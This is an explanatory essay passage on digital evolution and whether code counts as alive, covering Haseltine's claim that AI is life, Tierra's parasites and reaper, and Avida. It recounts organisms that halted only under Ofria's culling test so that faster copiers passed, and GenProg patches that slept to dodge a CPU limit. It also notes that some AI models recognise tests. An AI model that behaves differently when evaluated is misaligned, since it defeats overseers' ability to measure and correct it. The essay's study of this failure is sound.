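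A chemist can assemble a virus's genome from ordinary chemicals, but on its own the strand does nothing. Inside a cell, it directs the cell's machinery to copy it, errors accumulate and some variants survive. Haseltine counts this as life, and says that AI's need for data centres no more disqualifies it than a virus's need for cells or a human's need for an atmosphere does. Yeni Özgür Politika's *Yapay zeka ikinci yaşam formu mu?* (2026) summarises the rest of the argument, in which AI reproduces when a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are copied. In this account, variation comes from different designs, data and training methods, and selection comes from people keeping the models that perform well.

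Hawking had made the same reply about dependence, and it is a good one, but it doesn't help with reproduction. The virus's genome causes the cell to copy it, whereas a file of weights usually sits on a disk until a person or another program copies it. On Webster and Malcolm's scheme, that puts it closer to the photocopied page than to T4. (A later section covers whether language models can copy themselves when they act as agents.) An animal's food helps build and repair its body, but the energy a data centre uses only runs the model. A definition of life that only required people to copy, vary and select something that runs on electricity would also include spreadsheets.

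Two critics of such talk published just before the essay appeared, so neither was answering it. In *Please Stop It*, the journalist David Farrier (2026) insisted that AI is not alive and objected to coverage that made lines of code seem close to sentience. *Biology don't care* (2026), a post on the biology blog Pharyngula, criticized AI advocates for using the concepts of evolutionary biology crudely and ignorantly.

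An older definition is harder to reconcile with Haseltine's view. Genetic Literacy Project's *Defining life* (2019) presents John Loike and Robert Pollack's proposal that a living organism must have a genetic code that allows for reproduction, natural selection and individual mortality. They excluded robots because robots do not undergo natural selection. The mortality requirement also counts against an AI system being alive, since Haseltine presents the ability to back up and restore one as a practical form of immortality.

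Biologists have no agreed definition of life that could settle the dispute. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2026) grouped definitions from experts in several fields. One group, which included the definition from Chris Adami, a co-creator of Avida, described life as a self-replicating, complex system that manages coded information. A computer virus could reasonably count as alive under that description, but less so under Dawkins's.

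### What would follow from calling code alive

Whether a program counts as alive could matter for ethics. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* follows Aristotle in holding that being alive means being oriented toward continuing, growing and reproducing one's kind of life. It makes sense to ask how to help an oak thrive, but not a lump of iron ore. If a program were alive in this sense, things could go well or badly for it. Haseltine's four properties don't establish that, because influenza has them too and hardly anyone thinks that a vaccine wrongs the virus.

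Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Combining this with Haseltine's essay to conclude that AI is probably conscious would require "life" to mean the same thing in both, and a definition of life that includes influenza is a poor guide to what is conscious.

Calling a computer virus alive would not change how it behaves or how dangerous it is. The theory of natural selection would still apply to it only as far as Lewontin's principles hold, and the label would not give it a goal of surviving. Spafford compared experiments with computer viruses to experiments with smallpox or anthrax, because nobody can recall a virus after its release and even those meant to be harmless have caused damage through bugs. Spafford worried that the label would attract careless people to write more viruses. For those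 who still wanted to study such code, one suggestion was to build a computing environment so unlike any existing computer that the code could not run outside it.

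## Tierra: programs that compete under a rule of death

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built an environment of this kind in the winter of 1989. He had studied vines in the rain forests of Costa Rica and wanted to watch evolution happen inside a computer. *How I created life in a virtual universe* (Ray, 1993) traces the idea to an evening about ten years before he built the system, when a Go player from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mentioned that a program could copy itself. Ray reasoned that the copies ought to evolve if they contained occasional errors. He called the system Tierra, Spanish for Earth.

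### Why the programs could not run anywhere else

Ray first planned to use the machine code of an ordinary PC. According to the journalist Steven Levy (1992), in a book also called *Artificial Life*, he meant to label the PC a "containment facility" and put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. A careless or malicious person could still have carried a program to another machine. People there would have deleted the programs they could, and the variants hardest to eradicate would have kept copying themselves, much as DDT leaves behind resistant insects. In October 1989 Ray described the plan to a group of researchers in New Mexico. Two of them, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer (of Farmer and Belin), suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer and write the programs in a language that only it could run.

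Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued for evolving programs on a virtual machine. Code that evolved on a real computer might turn into a virus or worm, which would be hard to get rid of because it would keep changing. A program written for a virtual machine is only data to a real one, like a text file. A virtual machine can also be moved to new hardware when the old becomes obsolete. Random changes nearly always break real machine code, as they did the Core War programs in VENUS. Ray acknowledged that such code might therefore hardly evolve at all, which could make the danger moot, but this was another reason to design a machine whose programs could better tolerate random changes.

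Ray later wanted to let the programs move between computers on the internet, and he defended that plan on the same grounds in *Containment* (Ray, 1995). The simulator, which does not evolve, would carry the programs from one copy of Tierra to another as data. Ray compared this to email. He argued that no one can control the people who write email, and some of them are malicious, but their messages cause no trouble on the network because they are just data. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project. Ray (1996) described the virtual machine's protection as "absolute security".

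The comparison with email is weaker now, because many later viruses spread as attachments that the receiving computer ran. Data is harmless only as long as nothing executes it. Tierra is still much safer than email, because ordinary computers have no software that runs Tierran code. This protection depends on the simulator, regardless of what the programs have evolved to do, and a bug in the simulator could weaken it.

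### The memory and the first program

Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions in most of the early experiments. The language has 32 instructions, each five bits long. Some versions of Redcode, the language of Core War, have only ten, but a Redcode instruction also contains addresses, which by Ray's count makes about 100 billion possible instructions. Tierran instructions contain no numbers, so flipping a bit in one always gives another valid instruction.

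Tierra's instructions contain no numeric addresses, so Ray borrowed a way to direct jumps from biology, where a protein finds its partner by its complementary shape, wherever the partner is. Two of the 32 instructions, NOP 0 and NOP 1, do nothing when executed and serve as markers. If a jump instruction is followed by the pattern 0001, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1110 and continues from there. If it finds no match within a set distance, generally 200 to 400 instructions, it records an error and ignores the jump. The match can be in another program.

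Ray wrote one program in this language, 80 instructions long, to debug the simulator. He called it the ancestor. Its only function is to copy itself, and 48 of its instructions are markers. It works as follows:

1. It finds the marker at its beginning (1111) and the marker at its end (1110) and subtracts one address from the other to get its size.
2. It asks the system for a block of memory of that size.
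3. It calls its copying routine, which begins with the marker 1100 and copies the program into the new block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executes an instruction called DIVIDE, which makes the copy an independent program with a simulated processor of its own.

The original then goes back to step 2. It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy but only 813 for each later one, because it doesn't measure itself again.

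Unlike a Core War program, a Tierran program can write only in its own block and in the block where it is building a copy. It can read and run any other program's code but cannot damage it. Ray compared this arrangement to a semi-permeable cell membrane.

The programs also share processor time. The system cycles through them and lets each one execute a few instructions per turn. The experimenter chooses how that number depends on a program's length. If every program gets the same number, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer instructions to make a copy. If the number is proportional to length, the advantage disappears, and if it rises faster than length, long programs do better.

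### How the reaper works

Ray (1995) points out in *Artificial Death* that a self-copying program is an endless loop that never halts on its own, and that computers are too reliable for wear and tear to stop it. The copies would soon fill the memory and bring everything to a standstill. Tierra's operating system therefore includes a routine, called the reaper, that kills programs.

A run begins with one ancestor. After the system has executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 adult programs and their unfinished copies take up 80 per cent of the memory, and the reaper starts. It keeps the programs in a queue:

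- A new program joins at the bottom.
- When the system needs space, the reaper kills the program at the top.
- A program that causes an error moves up one place, unless the program above it has caused more errors.
- Two of the 32 instructions are hard to execute without an error. A program that executes one of them successfully moves down a place, unless it has caused more errors than the program below it.

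Badly flawed programs therefore rise quickly and die young. A program that makes no errors still tends to rise, because the reaper removes programs from above it while new ones arrive below. The risk of death increases with age, and good performance only delays death.

A killed program loses its memory block and its processor, but its code stays in the soup until another program overwrites it. Ray found that evolution continued even after he switched mutation off, because parasites (described below) copied so sloppily that they moved pieces of code from one program to another. He thought this probably happened because they could not distinguish live code from dead or unfinished code.

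A log in the simulator's manual, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998), gives an idea of how briefly these programs live. During the third million instructions of the run, 861 programs were born and 853 died, which works out to about 1,200 instructions per life. That is long enough for a program to finish its first copy, at 839 instructions, but not its second, at 1,652. This agrees with Ray's remark that programs in a newly filled soup generally reproduce only once before they die.

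Mutation comes from several sources. During copying, the system flips one randomly chosen bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies contain an error. It also flips a bit somewhere in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions executed. Ray compared these flips to damage from cosmic rays. Because of them, even a program that the reaper never reached would eventually stop working. Some instructions also misfire occasionally. For example, the one that adds 1 to a number may add 2 or nothing.

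Other designers used different rules of death instead of the queue. One had a program's instructions misfire more often as it aged and killed the program when they misfired every time. Another allowed each program six attempts at reproduction. A third designer, Skipper, added a "suicide" instruction that killed any program that executed it. Programs in that world benefited from carrying the instruction without executing it and from getting other programs to execute it.

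### One flipped bit makes a parasite

Ray expected to spend years getting anything to evolve. Most of the New Mexico group had warned him that random changes to a program would produce only junk. He first let the ancestor run freely on the night of 3 January 1990, with a bar chart showing how many programs there were of each length. As Levy describes, programs of 79 instructions appeared and overtook the original 80-instruction programs. Then programs of only 45 instructions began to multiply, although Ray had thought a program needed at least about 60 to copy itself.

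A single flipped bit can produce these short programs. The ancestor's copying routine starts with the marker 1100, whose third digit is instruction 42 of the program. If that digit changes from 0 to 1, the marker becomes 1110, the pattern that marks the program's end. A program with this mutation measures itself only to the false end and gets a length of 45. It then copies only its first 45 instructions, so the copy has no copying routine.

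The short program cannot copy itself alone. When it calls for a copying routine, the system searches the surrounding memory and finds an ancestor's routine if one is close enough. The short program's processor then runs the ancestor's code with the short program's location and size, and so copies the short program. Ray called the short program a parasite and the ancestor its host. The parasite does not harm the host directly, because it does not overwrite the host or use the host's processor time, but it competes with the host for space and time.

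The mutation is bound to turn up fairly soon. The ancestor has 400 bits, and in the run logged in the manual, about one copy in eight had a copying error. If each bit is equally likely to flip, this particular one should flip about once in 3,200 births. The log shows about 3,600 births in the first 4 million instructions, and soon afterwards it lists this parasite with a population of 14.

A rough calculation suggests that the parasite copies itself about 75 per cent faster than the ancestor, assuming that both get equal processor time and that the parasite always has a host within reach. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray's longer paper on the same system, prints the ancestor's code, whose copying loop executes 10 instructions for every instruction it copies. The ancestor is 80 instructions long, so the loop accounts for about 800 of the 813 instructions that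 a later copy takes, and everything else takes 13. A parasite using the same loop would need about 45 × 10 + 13 = 463, and 813 / 463 is about 1.76. If processor time were proportional to length, the parasite would get only 45/80 as much and would lose the whole advantage.

The parasites cannot take over completely, because they need hosts. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach. Each failed call counts as an error and moves the parasite up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, followed by the parasites, and the two populations rise and fall in the same kind of cycle as predators and prey. In one experiment without mutation, Ray started with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths, and only the eight shortest lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including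 the parasite's.

### Resistance, capture and cheating

The hosts then changed too. Ray placed a parasite between two programs of a certain 79-instruction type. The parasite made some copies at first but soon died out, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Levy explains that these hosts resisted parasites by no longer keeping a record of their location and size after making a copy. A parasite that ran their code lost its own record as well and could not copy itself again. The hosts had to measure themselves after every copy, which took extra processor time, but the protection outweighed this disadvantage.

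A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the hosts' resistance. It differed from the original parasite only in that seven consecutive instructions replaced a single one. According to Levy, the new parasites could measure themselves and so restore the information that the host's code had erased. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant hosts, and none could invade.

Other hosts gained from being parasitized, and Ray called them hyper-parasites. In an ordinary host, the copying routine returns control to whatever program called it. In a hyper-parasite, the routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop, so the parasite's processor stays there. After each copy, the hyper-parasite also measures itself and puts its own location and size in the processor's registers, the few numbers that the processor is working with. The parasite's processor now contains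 the hyper-parasite's details and copies the hyper-parasite from then on. The captured parasite may stay alive in the reaper's queue for some time, but it produces only copies of a different program. (A later section asks whether selection protects the individual or the code.)

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a soup full of close relatives. Programs then evolved that could copy themselves only next to others of their kind. One type, 61 instructions long, jumps to a marker that is at its end instead of its beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour and execution continues into the beginning of the first program. Without such a neighbour, the program fails. Ray called these programs social. The arrangement apparently spread because it let them use shorter markers, which helped make them 24 per cent smaller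 than the ancestor. A different type of cooperation appeared too, but it worked only if the two programs touched, and the type that tolerated a gap prevailed.

Cheaters, which were only 27 instructions long, appeared next. A cheater sits between two cooperating programs and intercepts control as it passes from one to the other. It loads its own location and size into the processor and lets execution continue, so the cooperating program copies the cheater. Hyper-parasites used the same method, but cheaters used it on programs that had not exploited them.

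The whole sequence took about a billion instructions. Levy reports that parasites and an arms race appear in run after run, but when the manual was written, Ray had analysed only one run closely enough to reconstruct the full succession. It is therefore well supported that parasitism and resistance regularly evolve, but the later stages may depend more on chance.

### What the reaper favours and what competition favours

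Every program faces the reaper, but the reaper's own rules favour only programs that make few errors and finish a copy before reaching the top of the queue. Those rules don't depend on a program's length or speed, or on what it does to other programs.

Those traits come from competition for space and processor time, and Ray's settings let us separate the two pressures. Every run had a reaper, so the reaper alone cannot explain why runs that shared out processor time differently evolved in different directions. When the setting favoured short programs, small parasites multiplied. When it favoured long ones, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. With the neutral setting, program lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800.

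Competition can also eliminate a program that copies itself successfully. One type with 89 instructions had to execute about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to make a copy. In a soup with a 79-instruction rival and no mutation, it died out in less than a million instructions. The reaper killed it off because the rival's faster copying kept filling the memory.

None of the main adaptations Ray describes is a way of living longer. Parasites need less processor time to copy themselves, hyper-parasites take over other programs' processor time, and cooperators manage with less code. Even resistance protects a host only from competition, because an ordinary parasite doesn't directly shorten its host's life. Selection in Tierra seems to have favored faster copying much more than longer life. This is to be expected, since a typical program has time for only one or two copies and gains a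 lot by making the next one sooner.

Ray let programs evolve under a setting that favoured short ones. Within a few hours, the 80-instruction ancestor had evolved into a program of 22 instructions. The new program executed 146 instructions to make its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839, a 5.75-fold improvement. Other runs got stuck at longer lengths, such as 27 or 30 instructions, and never reached 22 however long they continued. Programs improved fastest when about one in four had a copying error in each generation. At higher error rates, the whole population often died out.

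Some programs also evolved to exploit the way the system allocated resources. In one long run, in which processor time was proportional to the size of a program's memory block, Ray examined a program still present after 15 billion instructions. It was 36 instructions long but reserved a block of 72, which doubled its processor time. It had also evolved loop unrolling, a technique human programmers use. It copied three instructions on each pass instead of one, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished.

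Several of Tierra's rules stop less useful mutants. Without a limit on how much memory a program can request, a mutant that miscalculates a size may request the entire soup. This is the most destructive thing a Tierran program can do, because the reaper then kills large numbers of programs to make room. The system also prevents a program from dividing if its copy is too short or mostly empty, because mutants would otherwise produce huge numbers of tiny or blank programs.

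Ray later used death more deliberately, to select directly for a behaviour he wanted. In the network version of Tierra, programs could move between computers, but this required more complex code than copying locally, and selection in the original Tierra had favoured short, simple programs. Ray's solution was to kill every program on a computer at intervals, so that only lines of programs that had sent copies elsewhere could survive (Ray, 1997, *The Apocalypse*).

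### Ray's definition of life

Ray considered a system living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. This definition excluded Core War programs, computer viruses and worms, which copy themselves but are unlikely to evolve. He wanted synthetic life to evolve structures or processes that its creator had not designed or foreseen. He did not regard Tierra as a simulation of life. Because his first program had produced such evolution in the first language he designed, he concluded that creating life must be rather easy.

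The definition is much shorter than the list Spafford applied to viruses, and it omits metabolism and stability. Whether Tierra counts as alive also depends on whether its evolution is open-ended, which is doubtful because the runs eventually stop producing new kinds of program. The 45-instruction parasite is another difficulty because it cannot copy itself without a host. Ray's definition refers to a system, so perhaps the community of hosts and parasites is alive even if the parasite is not. In either case, the definition does not require a program to have anything to lose.

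Tierran programs keep a very simple record of themselves. The ancestor measures where it begins and how long it is, and a parasite that loses this information cannot continue. Programs use this record to copy themselves, and it contains nothing about their age or their chances of being killed. None of the 32 original instructions lets a program find out its place in the reaper's queue, or even whether it has just caused an error, though some later versions of the language include an instruction that tests for errors. A program in the first version could not detect that it was close to death, so it could not have changed its behaviour to avoid dying.

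## Avida: organisms that passed a culling test by playing dead

In Avida, a later system similar to Tierra, the computer scientist Charles Ofria set up a test that decided which programs to delete, in order to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Programs evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test and copied themselves faster than their ancestors everywhere else.

### How Avida works

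Avida grew out of an attempt to make Tierran programs do arithmetic. In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami wanted programs to evolve the ability to add two numbers without being shown how. He monitored the numbers each program read and wrote, and gave extra processor time to any program that output the sum of two inputs. This worked for simple tasks, but Tierra was awkward for controlled experiments. In the summer of 1993 Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami to write Avida as a replacement. Ofria and Wilke describe the software in detail in *Avida*.

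The Avida world has a fixed number of cells, usually arranged in a grid where each cell has eight neighbours. Each cell holds one organism, which has its own simulated processor and a program of typically 50 to 1,000 instructions. When an organism finishes copying itself, Avida puts the copy in the parent's cell or a neighbouring one and kills any organism already there. The experimenter can have Avida choose the cell at random or choose the one with the oldest occupant. If the choice is random, about half of all organisms die before they have any offspring.

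By default, organisms can't die any other way. They also can't read or overwrite one another's code, so parasites like Tierra's can't arise. An organism leaves more descendants mainly by copying itself sooner or making copies that are more likely to work.

An Avida organism can copy itself sooner by performing logic tasks. Organisms read 32-bit numbers from their surroundings, perform operations on them and output the results. The standard environment rewards nine operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and marks the bits that match. Each task raises the organism's merit, which sets the speed of its processor, so an organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time. The new speed takes effect when the organism next divides, and its offspring inherits it.

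Avida checks only whether an answer is correct, not how the program arrived at it. The inputs were originally 16 bits long, and some organisms evolved to guess at random because guessing often took less time than doing the computation, so the designers changed the inputs to 32 bits.

### Copying fast and copying reliably

Ofria's test was part of research on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. The best-known result of that research, from 2001, is called "survival of the flattest". When each copy has an average of one or more errors, most offspring differ from their parent, so it matters how well a program works after a random change. Suppose one organism makes ten copies in the time another takes to make six. If three in ten of the first organism's copies work and eight in ten of the second's do, the first has 3 working offspring on average and the second has 4.8, so the second's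 line will win even though it copies more slowly.

The name comes from picturing copying speed as height on a landscape of possible programs. A fast but fragile program is on a narrow peak, where almost any mutation leads steeply down, while a slow but robust one is on a low, broad hill. Claus Wilke said in a Caltech announcement that organisms can trade speed for robustness and vice versa.

To test this, the team took 40 strains that had already evolved in Avida and let each one evolve for another 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one. In most of the resulting pairs, the strain evolved at the high rate copied itself more slowly. The team then made the two strains in a pair compete, using only pairs in which the low-rate strain was clearly faster. The faster strain always won when mutations were rare, but the slower one always won once the mutation rate was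 high enough.

Robustness also evolves when researchers aren't looking for it. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved programs that kept growing until they were mostly junk code, which could be removed without changing what the programs did. The junk didn't make the programs better at their tasks, but it made random changes less likely to hit code that mattered, so their offspring were more likely to work as they did.

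Ofria wanted to study robustness separately from copying speed. In an ordinary run the two improve together, because some mutations help an organism perform tasks and others make its code harder to break, so he decided to block only the mutations that increased the copying rate.

### A test that always used the same numbers

Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused the run and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stopped rising for a while, as expected, but then began to rise again.

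According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria was puzzled for some time before he found the reason. The test environment gave every organism the same input numbers, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. Their replication rate in the test was therefore zero, regardless of how fast they copied themselves in the population.

Ofria's rule deleted only mutants that tested as faster than their parents, so an organism that seemed dead could pass. In general, no procedure can tell for certain whether a program will ever copy itself (computer scientists call this the halting problem). Avida's standard test environment therefore runs a program up to a time limit and assumes it is dead if it hasn't copied itself by then.

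The anecdote doesn't include the organisms' code, but Avida's instructions make it easy for a program to behave differently in the test. A program can load inputs into its registers, compare two of them and run different code depending on the result. If the comparison leads to the copying loop for most inputs but not for the ones in the test, the program copies itself normally in the population and halts in the test. It doesn't need to contain the test's numbers, since it could use any property that they had and ordinary inputs usually lacked.

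Avida organisms could probably evolve such a dependence on the inputs easily. In a separate experiment, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, which takes at least 19 coordinated instructions, when simpler tasks were also rewarded. None of 50 populations evolved it when EQU was the only rewarded task.

The halting probably evolved before the extra speed, since the test would have eliminated any faster mutant that did not halt. At first, halting would have had no benefit, because the test did not threaten organisms that copied at their parent's rate. But it would have done little harm if the test's numbers rarely came up in the population. When a descendant of a halting organism later acquired a mutation for speed, the test did not detect it, and the two traits could spread together.

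The test may have helped preserve the trick. If Ofria's system measured parents in the same environment, a parent that halted there would have had a replication rate of zero. Any offspring that no longer halted there would then have seemed to replicate faster than its parent, and the system would have deleted it.

### Random inputs and the odds of passing once

Ofria next made the test draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the population's inputs. This helped, but copying rates still went up. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up, so some of them happened not to perform a task during the test. This randomness could have come from the inputs. For example, a program that does a task only when its first input is odd will do it about half the time.

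An invented example shows how this helps an organism spread. Suppose that a task would double an organism's copying rate if the organism always did it, and that a mutant does it half the time. The mutant has a 50 per cent chance of doing the task in the test and being deleted. Otherwise it looks no faster than its parent and passes. In the population it then copies itself 1.5 times as often as its rivals, on average. By the time a rival's line has doubled ten times, to 1,024 organisms, the mutant's line has doubled fifteen times, to 32,768, provided there is room for both to grow. The mutant's line is then 32 times as large, or 16 times after allowing for the 50 per cent chance that the mutant was deleted in the test.

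The mutant takes the risk once, but its advantage compounds. By the time its rivals have doubled twice, it has doubled three times and has eight descendants to their four, which exactly makes up for the risk. A mutant that did the task nine times out of ten would pass only one test in ten, but its line would double 19 times while its rivals' doubled ten times. If it passed, it would have 512 times as many descendants as they did, and on average it would have about 51 times as many, so the riskier behaviour does better over that period.

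Ofria's test was harder than this, because a descendant with a new mutation had to take it again. If a fifth of the mutant's copies carry a new mutation and the test removes half of those, the line grows by a factor of 1.9 each round instead of 2. After fifteen rounds it has about 15,000 members, still almost fifteen times as many as a rival's line.

Giving each mutant several tests would let fewer through but would not stop them all. The mutant in the example would pass ten independent tests about once in 1,000 attempts, and by Ofria and Wilke's figures, an ordinary desktop computer of the time could run 10,000 organisms for 20,000 generations in a day, which is around 200 million births. Running each mutant many times and averaging the results would work better, because enough runs would reveal that a mutant copies 1.5 times as fast on average.

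### Measuring copying in the population

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the population itself instead of relying on a separate test. The system followed these rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would otherwise have copied faster than its ancestors.

The system now measured organisms in ordinary life, so they could no longer escape culling by behaving differently under test. Doing a task only half the time didn't help either, because it still raised the copying rate that the system measured. Comparing organisms with their ancestors, not only their parents, would also make it harder for a line to speed up through many very small steps.

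The repair can act only once an organism has begun to do what the experimenter wants to prevent. This limitation did not matter in Avida because a program that briefly ran too fast did no harm.

### How far to trust the story

Almost all of this rests on Ofria's own account. Lehman and colleagues, who include Ofria, asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. They describe the collection as fact-checked. However, the anecdote doesn't include the number of runs, the copying rates or an example of an evolved program. It is also unclear how many populations evolved to play dead or how many generations it took. Since the editors were looking for surprises, the collection can't be used to estimate how often a test like this works as planned.

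Ofria told the first part of the story to Discover (2005) thirteen years before the collection first appeared. In that version, organisms that recognised the test stopped processing numbers, whereas in the collection they stopped copying themselves. Either response would have hidden the extra speed they gained from processing numbers, but only an organism that stopped copying itself would have seemed dead to the test. The random inputs and the final repair appear only in the later account.

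*Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) provides independent evidence that researchers screened mutations in this way. In it, the microbiologist Richard Lenski, who worked with Avida at the same university as Ofria, describes an experiment that tested every new mutation before allowing or disallowing it. Lenski had a different purpose, which was to find out how much neutral and harmful mutations contribute to adaptation in the long run. Ofria and Wilke's summary of the survival-of-the-flattest experiment does not mention a culling test, so the episode may come from a side project that never became a paper.

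That would not be unusual. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers generally report only the final, successful experiments, and that surprises tend to distract from the question a researcher is trying to answer. Nobody seems to have published a replication, although Avida is free and the experiment would be cheap to repeat. The mechanism is simple enough to make the story believable. The story is good evidence that a culling test can fail this way, but almost no evidence of how often that happens.

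### Why no one had to intend a deception

Ofria told Discover that when the organisms met the test, they "said, 'Let's play dead.'" This is a natural way to describe the behaviour, but we can explain it without assuming that the organisms decided to play dead.

The system kept or deleted a mutant based on how fast it copied itself in one environment, but the number of descendants it then had depended on how fast it copied itself in another. Under these rules, the most successful programs are slow in the first environment and fast in the second, regardless of the mechanism. Such programs could evolve as long as the environments differed detectably, which the fixed inputs ensured, and programs inherited different responses to that difference. They didn't have to represent the test, their own deletion or an experimenter who could be fooled.

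This is still self-preserving behaviour, and it is more sophisticated than the redundant write instruction in the earlier example of the 1,000 programs, because it depends on the circumstances. But it doesn't pass the test for a self-preservation goal. If the old test numbers had turned up in the population, an organism with the halting trick would have stopped copying there too, for no benefit. When Ofria changed the inputs, an organism that relied on the old numbers had no way to work out a new defence. Other variants had to arise and spread. From the outside, the population looked like a single opponent that kept finding ways round the rules, but the persistence came from selection acting on a succession of programs, each of which had only its inherited responses. (Some current AI models also recognise when they are being tested, and a later section discusses whether their training selects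 for this.)

As in Tierra, selection favored copying. Halting in the test protected only organisms that copied faster than their parents, and it spread because it allowed that faster copying to continue. It would therefore also be misleading to say that the organisms evolved to stay alive.

### Repaired programs that slept

In at least one other evolved system, programs have got around a rule by being inactive. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looks back on GenProg, which evolves patches for faulty C programs. Under its fitness function, the more test cases a patched program passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. In one project, the fitness function also limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent endless computation. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping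 program does no computation, so it never reached the limit.

In both GenProg and Avida, the experimenter's rule measured activity, and programs satisfied it by doing nothing. In GenProg, the score alone decided whether a program had offspring, so a program that always slept could do as well as one that slept only during the test. But an Avida organism had to copy itself in the population to leave descendants, and halt in the test, so selection favoured organisms that behaved differently in the two settings.

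## Replicators that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a copying program that a person wrote, but chance can also produce self-copiers in Avida. The shortest are eight instructions long, and a random search of a billion programs of that length found six. Avida's users had assumed this would never happen. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) calculates how long it would take to find a typical hand-written ancestor of 15 instructions by chance. If it were the only self-copier of its length, a thousand processors that each tried a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years.

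### A soup of random bytes

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without any self-copying program. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each and ran the strings as programs. Their language, BFF, extends a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck and has ten instructions. Four move two pointers, called heads, along the string. Two add 1 to a byte or subtract 1 from it, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the ends of a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing, so a random string contains only two or three instructions on average.

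The strings interact in rounds, called epochs. Each interaction has three steps:

1. The simulator picks two strings at random and joins them end to end.
2. It runs the resulting 128 bytes as one program, up to a limit of 8,192 steps.
3. It cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup.

Instructions and data are the same bytes, so a running program can rewrite itself and its partner. The simulator has no fitness function, and it never adds or removes a string. Apart from random mutation at a rate of 0.024 per cent, the programs make all the changes.

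In many runs, copies of a single program eventually took over the soup. One such program is a short loop in which one head reads forward through the program while the other writes backward through its partner. The copy is written in reverse, but it matches the original because the program reads the same in both directions.

To detect a takeover, the team measured how much of the soup's order comes from repeated sequences. They took the entropy of the individual bytes, which is high when many different values are about equally common, and subtracted the soup's compressed size in bits per byte. Random bytes have an entropy of about 8 bits each and don't compress, so they score about 0. A soup made of one repeated string of 64 different bytes has an entropy of 6 bits per byte but compresses to almost nothing, so it scores nearly 6.

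Of 1,000 runs, 40 per cent made the transition within about 16,000 epochs. To check whether luck in the starting bytes could explain this, the team counted the runs that made the transition within 128 epochs, and found only 3 of 1,000. When they planted one hand-written self-copier at the start, 22 per cent did. If a self-copier takes over about a fifth of the time, the 3 early transitions suggest that perhaps 14 of the 1,000 unseeded runs had one at or near the start, far too few to account for the 40 per cent. Turning mutation off made little difference. With no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, about half of the runs made the transition.

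### Chance finds them and copying spreads them

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Two of them have since helped to revise that explanation. The 2024 measure could detect a self-copier only after it had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) instead tested individual programs. Their detector joins a program to random bytes, runs the pair, and joins the copy to new random bytes. It repeats this for five generations in several parallel chains. If enough bytes still match at the end, the program counts as a self-copier.

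In the BFF variant the team mainly used, the soup produced its first self-copier after an average of 5 million programs. Drawing completely random strings took 29 million, but only 450,000 when half of the bytes in each string were instructions. So interaction between programs is not an especially good way to find self-copiers. When the team limited how far programs could build on earlier copied fragments, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

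This fits the 2024 result without mutation, because interactions also change bytes more or less blindly, and it fits the results in other languages. One version of Forth allows a self-copier of a single byte, and nearly all runs made the transition within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, the shortest self-copier the 2024 team could write was 60 bytes long. No self-copier appeared by chance in billions of executions, even in a variant where 25 bytes were enough, though a planted one would quickly take over. The length of the shortest self-copier seems to matter a great deal, though it is probably not the only factor.

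### What lasts before and after copying begins

Before any program copies itself, a byte lasts only if nothing overwrites it. In a later account, Antikythera's *Origins*, Agüera y Arcas calls the early changes "arbitrary and purposeless". The 2024 team tracked these changes by giving every byte a label that travelled with it when a program copied it. The soup began with 8 million labels. In a run where no replicator took over, the number fell gradually to about 3 million and stayed there. During a takeover, it dropped suddenly and a few labels dominated.

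Writers on evolution disagree about whether survival without reproduction can count as natural selection. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* describes Doolittle's proposal that it can, since some individuals have traits that help them last. It also cites Godfrey-Smith, who called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". *The evolution of Gaia(s)* points out that such sorting removes whatever doesn't last but doesn't explain why anything would tend to acquire traits that help it last. For example, a byte that survives a thousand epochs in the soup doesn't make other bytes more durable.

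Once programs in the soup can copy themselves, a pattern can outlast any string that carries it, even though each string is more likely to be overwritten than before. When two self-copiers interact, whichever runs first overwrites the other, so each copy has roughly an even chance of disappearing in each interaction. It is usually replaced by another copy of much the same program.

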